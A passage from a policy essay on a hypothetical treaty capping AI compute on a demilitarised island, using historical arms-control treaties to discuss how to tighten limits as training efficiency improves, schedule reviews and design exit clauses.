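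A and B would therefore need to know which of their aims they could give up. A revision like Montreux would let the host run military AI on the island while both rivals stayed out. They might accept that if they trusted the host to remain independent, but Turkey joined NATO in 1952, and the Soviet Union then faced a fortified strait controlled by its rival's ally. Montreux also led to a dispute over the Greek islands of Lemnos and Samothrace, which the Lausanne rules had demilitarised along with the straits. Greece says the new convention ended the islands' demilitarisation, and Turkey now says it did not. A revised treaty should list every old restriction and state whether it still applies.

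The parties to the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) were less successful. Its equal ceilings on the tanks and other weapons of NATO and the Warsaw Pact were out of date within a year because the Pact dissolved. In 1996 the parties agreed to loosen the limits on Russian and Ukrainian forces at the northern and southern edges of the treaty area. In 1999 they signed an adapted version with a ceiling for each country instead of each bloc. NATO members then refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, and it never entered into force. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and left in 2023.

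The revisions to the Straits regime and the CFE Treaty were both meant to fit a changed balance of power. At Montreux, the other powers wanted Turkey's friendship and kept the talks to the Straits. NATO members tied the adapted CFE Treaty to a separate dispute over troops, which gave them leverage on an important matter but left the old limits in place long after they had stopped making sense. According to Lippert, new technology can also upset an agreed balance by making permitted weapons more capable.

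Another difficulty is that falling compute needs would require A and B to tighten the island's restrictions, whereas Montreux, the 1996 changes and the extra Egyptian troops in Sinai all relaxed restrictions. A power that had learned to do more with 10 megawatts would lose the most from a lower limit. In his thesis, Lippert examined 29 European agreements since 1918 and found that only seven altered the existing balance or front line, which gives little reason to expect the stronger side to give up an advantage at a review meeting.

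Rivals have occasionally tightened a limit they had agreed on. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union amended the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to allow each of them one missile-defence site instead of two. Neither had a second site in operation, so neither had to dismantle one. A and B would likewise find it easiest to lower the island's limit while nobody there was close to reaching it.

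### Changing the number in time

Scher and colleagues try to make tightening faster by letting the head of a technical body change the limits on training and on unmonitored chips immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it, and the United States and China could each veto approval. Speed would help because progress can come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the usual rate. After a jump of that size, a job that had needed 30 megawatts would need only about 4, with hardly any warning.

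But the veto favours whichever power benefits from the old limit, which only has to wait a month. A and B could reverse the default and keep a lower limit in force unless both agreed to raise it. Each would then worry about who ran the technical body. They could avoid giving one official so much power by writing a schedule into the treaty, under which the limit fell every year unless both agreed to stop it.

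If the island's limit were divided by 3 each year, it would fall from 10 megawatts to 3.3 after one year and 1.1 after two. The smallest site that B could reliably find has roughly 1,000 chips and draws about 1.5 megawatts. The limit would drop below that size in about 21 months, or in 13 months at a factor of 6 and about four years at a factor of 1.6. After that, further cuts would mostly restrict honest operators, such as the hospital, because B could not reliably detect violations.

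Scher and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own plan. If training became three times more efficient each year, the limit of 16 unmonitored chips would have to fall to five after one year and about two after another. Eventually ordinary home computers would be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try, so they want to ban research that makes training more efficient. Article VIII of a related draft treaty covers better training methods, training spread over many sites, more efficient chips and alternatives to machine learning, and it lets officials redraw these categories as the field changes. Even so, Scher and colleagues concede that a new approach needing far less computation could defeat their agreement.

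The island treaty could not usefully include such a ban, because engineers in A, B and every other country would go on improving their methods, and anyone on the island could read the results. A and B can only adapt to this progress, so it is important to measure it.

A joint laboratory could train a test model each year with the computation that the island's limit allows, and report what the model can do. A and B could also follow published test results. In simulations, a method by Ho and colleagues usually detected a doubling in the pace of AI progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of simulations in which the pace had not changed. Such a signal would justify calling a meeting, but the risk of a false alarm makes it a poor reason to cut the limit automatically.

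A schedule based on past rates could also be too slow if AI takes over more of the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no additional chips or researchers. It did in 49 per cent of his simulations. The result depended most on how fast efficiency improves, and he notes that existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. His model also leaves out the chips needed for experiments, and a shortage of them could slow progress. The figure is too uncertain to use in a treaty, but it is a reason to let the parties speed up the schedule.

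### Reviews and exits

Arms treaties often provide for a review every five years. In that time, a factor of 3 a year compounds to 243 and a factor of 6 to nearly 7,800, so A and B would need to meet at least once a year. More frequent reviews would give a dissatisfied power more chances to demand something unrelated, as NATO members did over Georgia and Moldova. The parties could reduce this risk by limiting the yearly meeting to the number and the test results, and by agreeing that the schedule continues if they fail to reach a decision. Questions about the island's status could wait for a less frequent conference. Since 1991, any party with a vote under the Antarctic Treaty has been able to call a conference to review the whole treaty, and none has done so.

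A power that can leave an agreement lawfully has less reason to cheat in secret. In the condition for compliance, a cheater benefits from the delay before the other side responds. A power that gives notice gives up that advantage, provided that it may not start building until the notice expires and inspectors stay until then. An exit clause may also encourage a power to leave, and the United States used one in December 2001, when it gave six months' notice that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. But Russia renounced its Black Sea limits in 1870 even though it had no such clause to use.

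The notice period should therefore be at least as long as B would need to prepare a response. Montreux requires two years' notice, which would probably be enough for B to build a comparable site, but six months might not be. A long notice period would not help if A had already trained the model it wanted at home and needed only a few chips on the island to run it.

A and B could also let either party abandon the 10-megawatt limit without ending the rest of the treaty. The limit would probably become obsolete first, because the ban on the rivals' own organisations does not depend on how much computation a model needs, and neither would a ban on stationing AI-guided weapons. If abandoning the limit ended the whole treaty, a new training method could give a power that wanted its soldiers on the island a respectable reason to send them.
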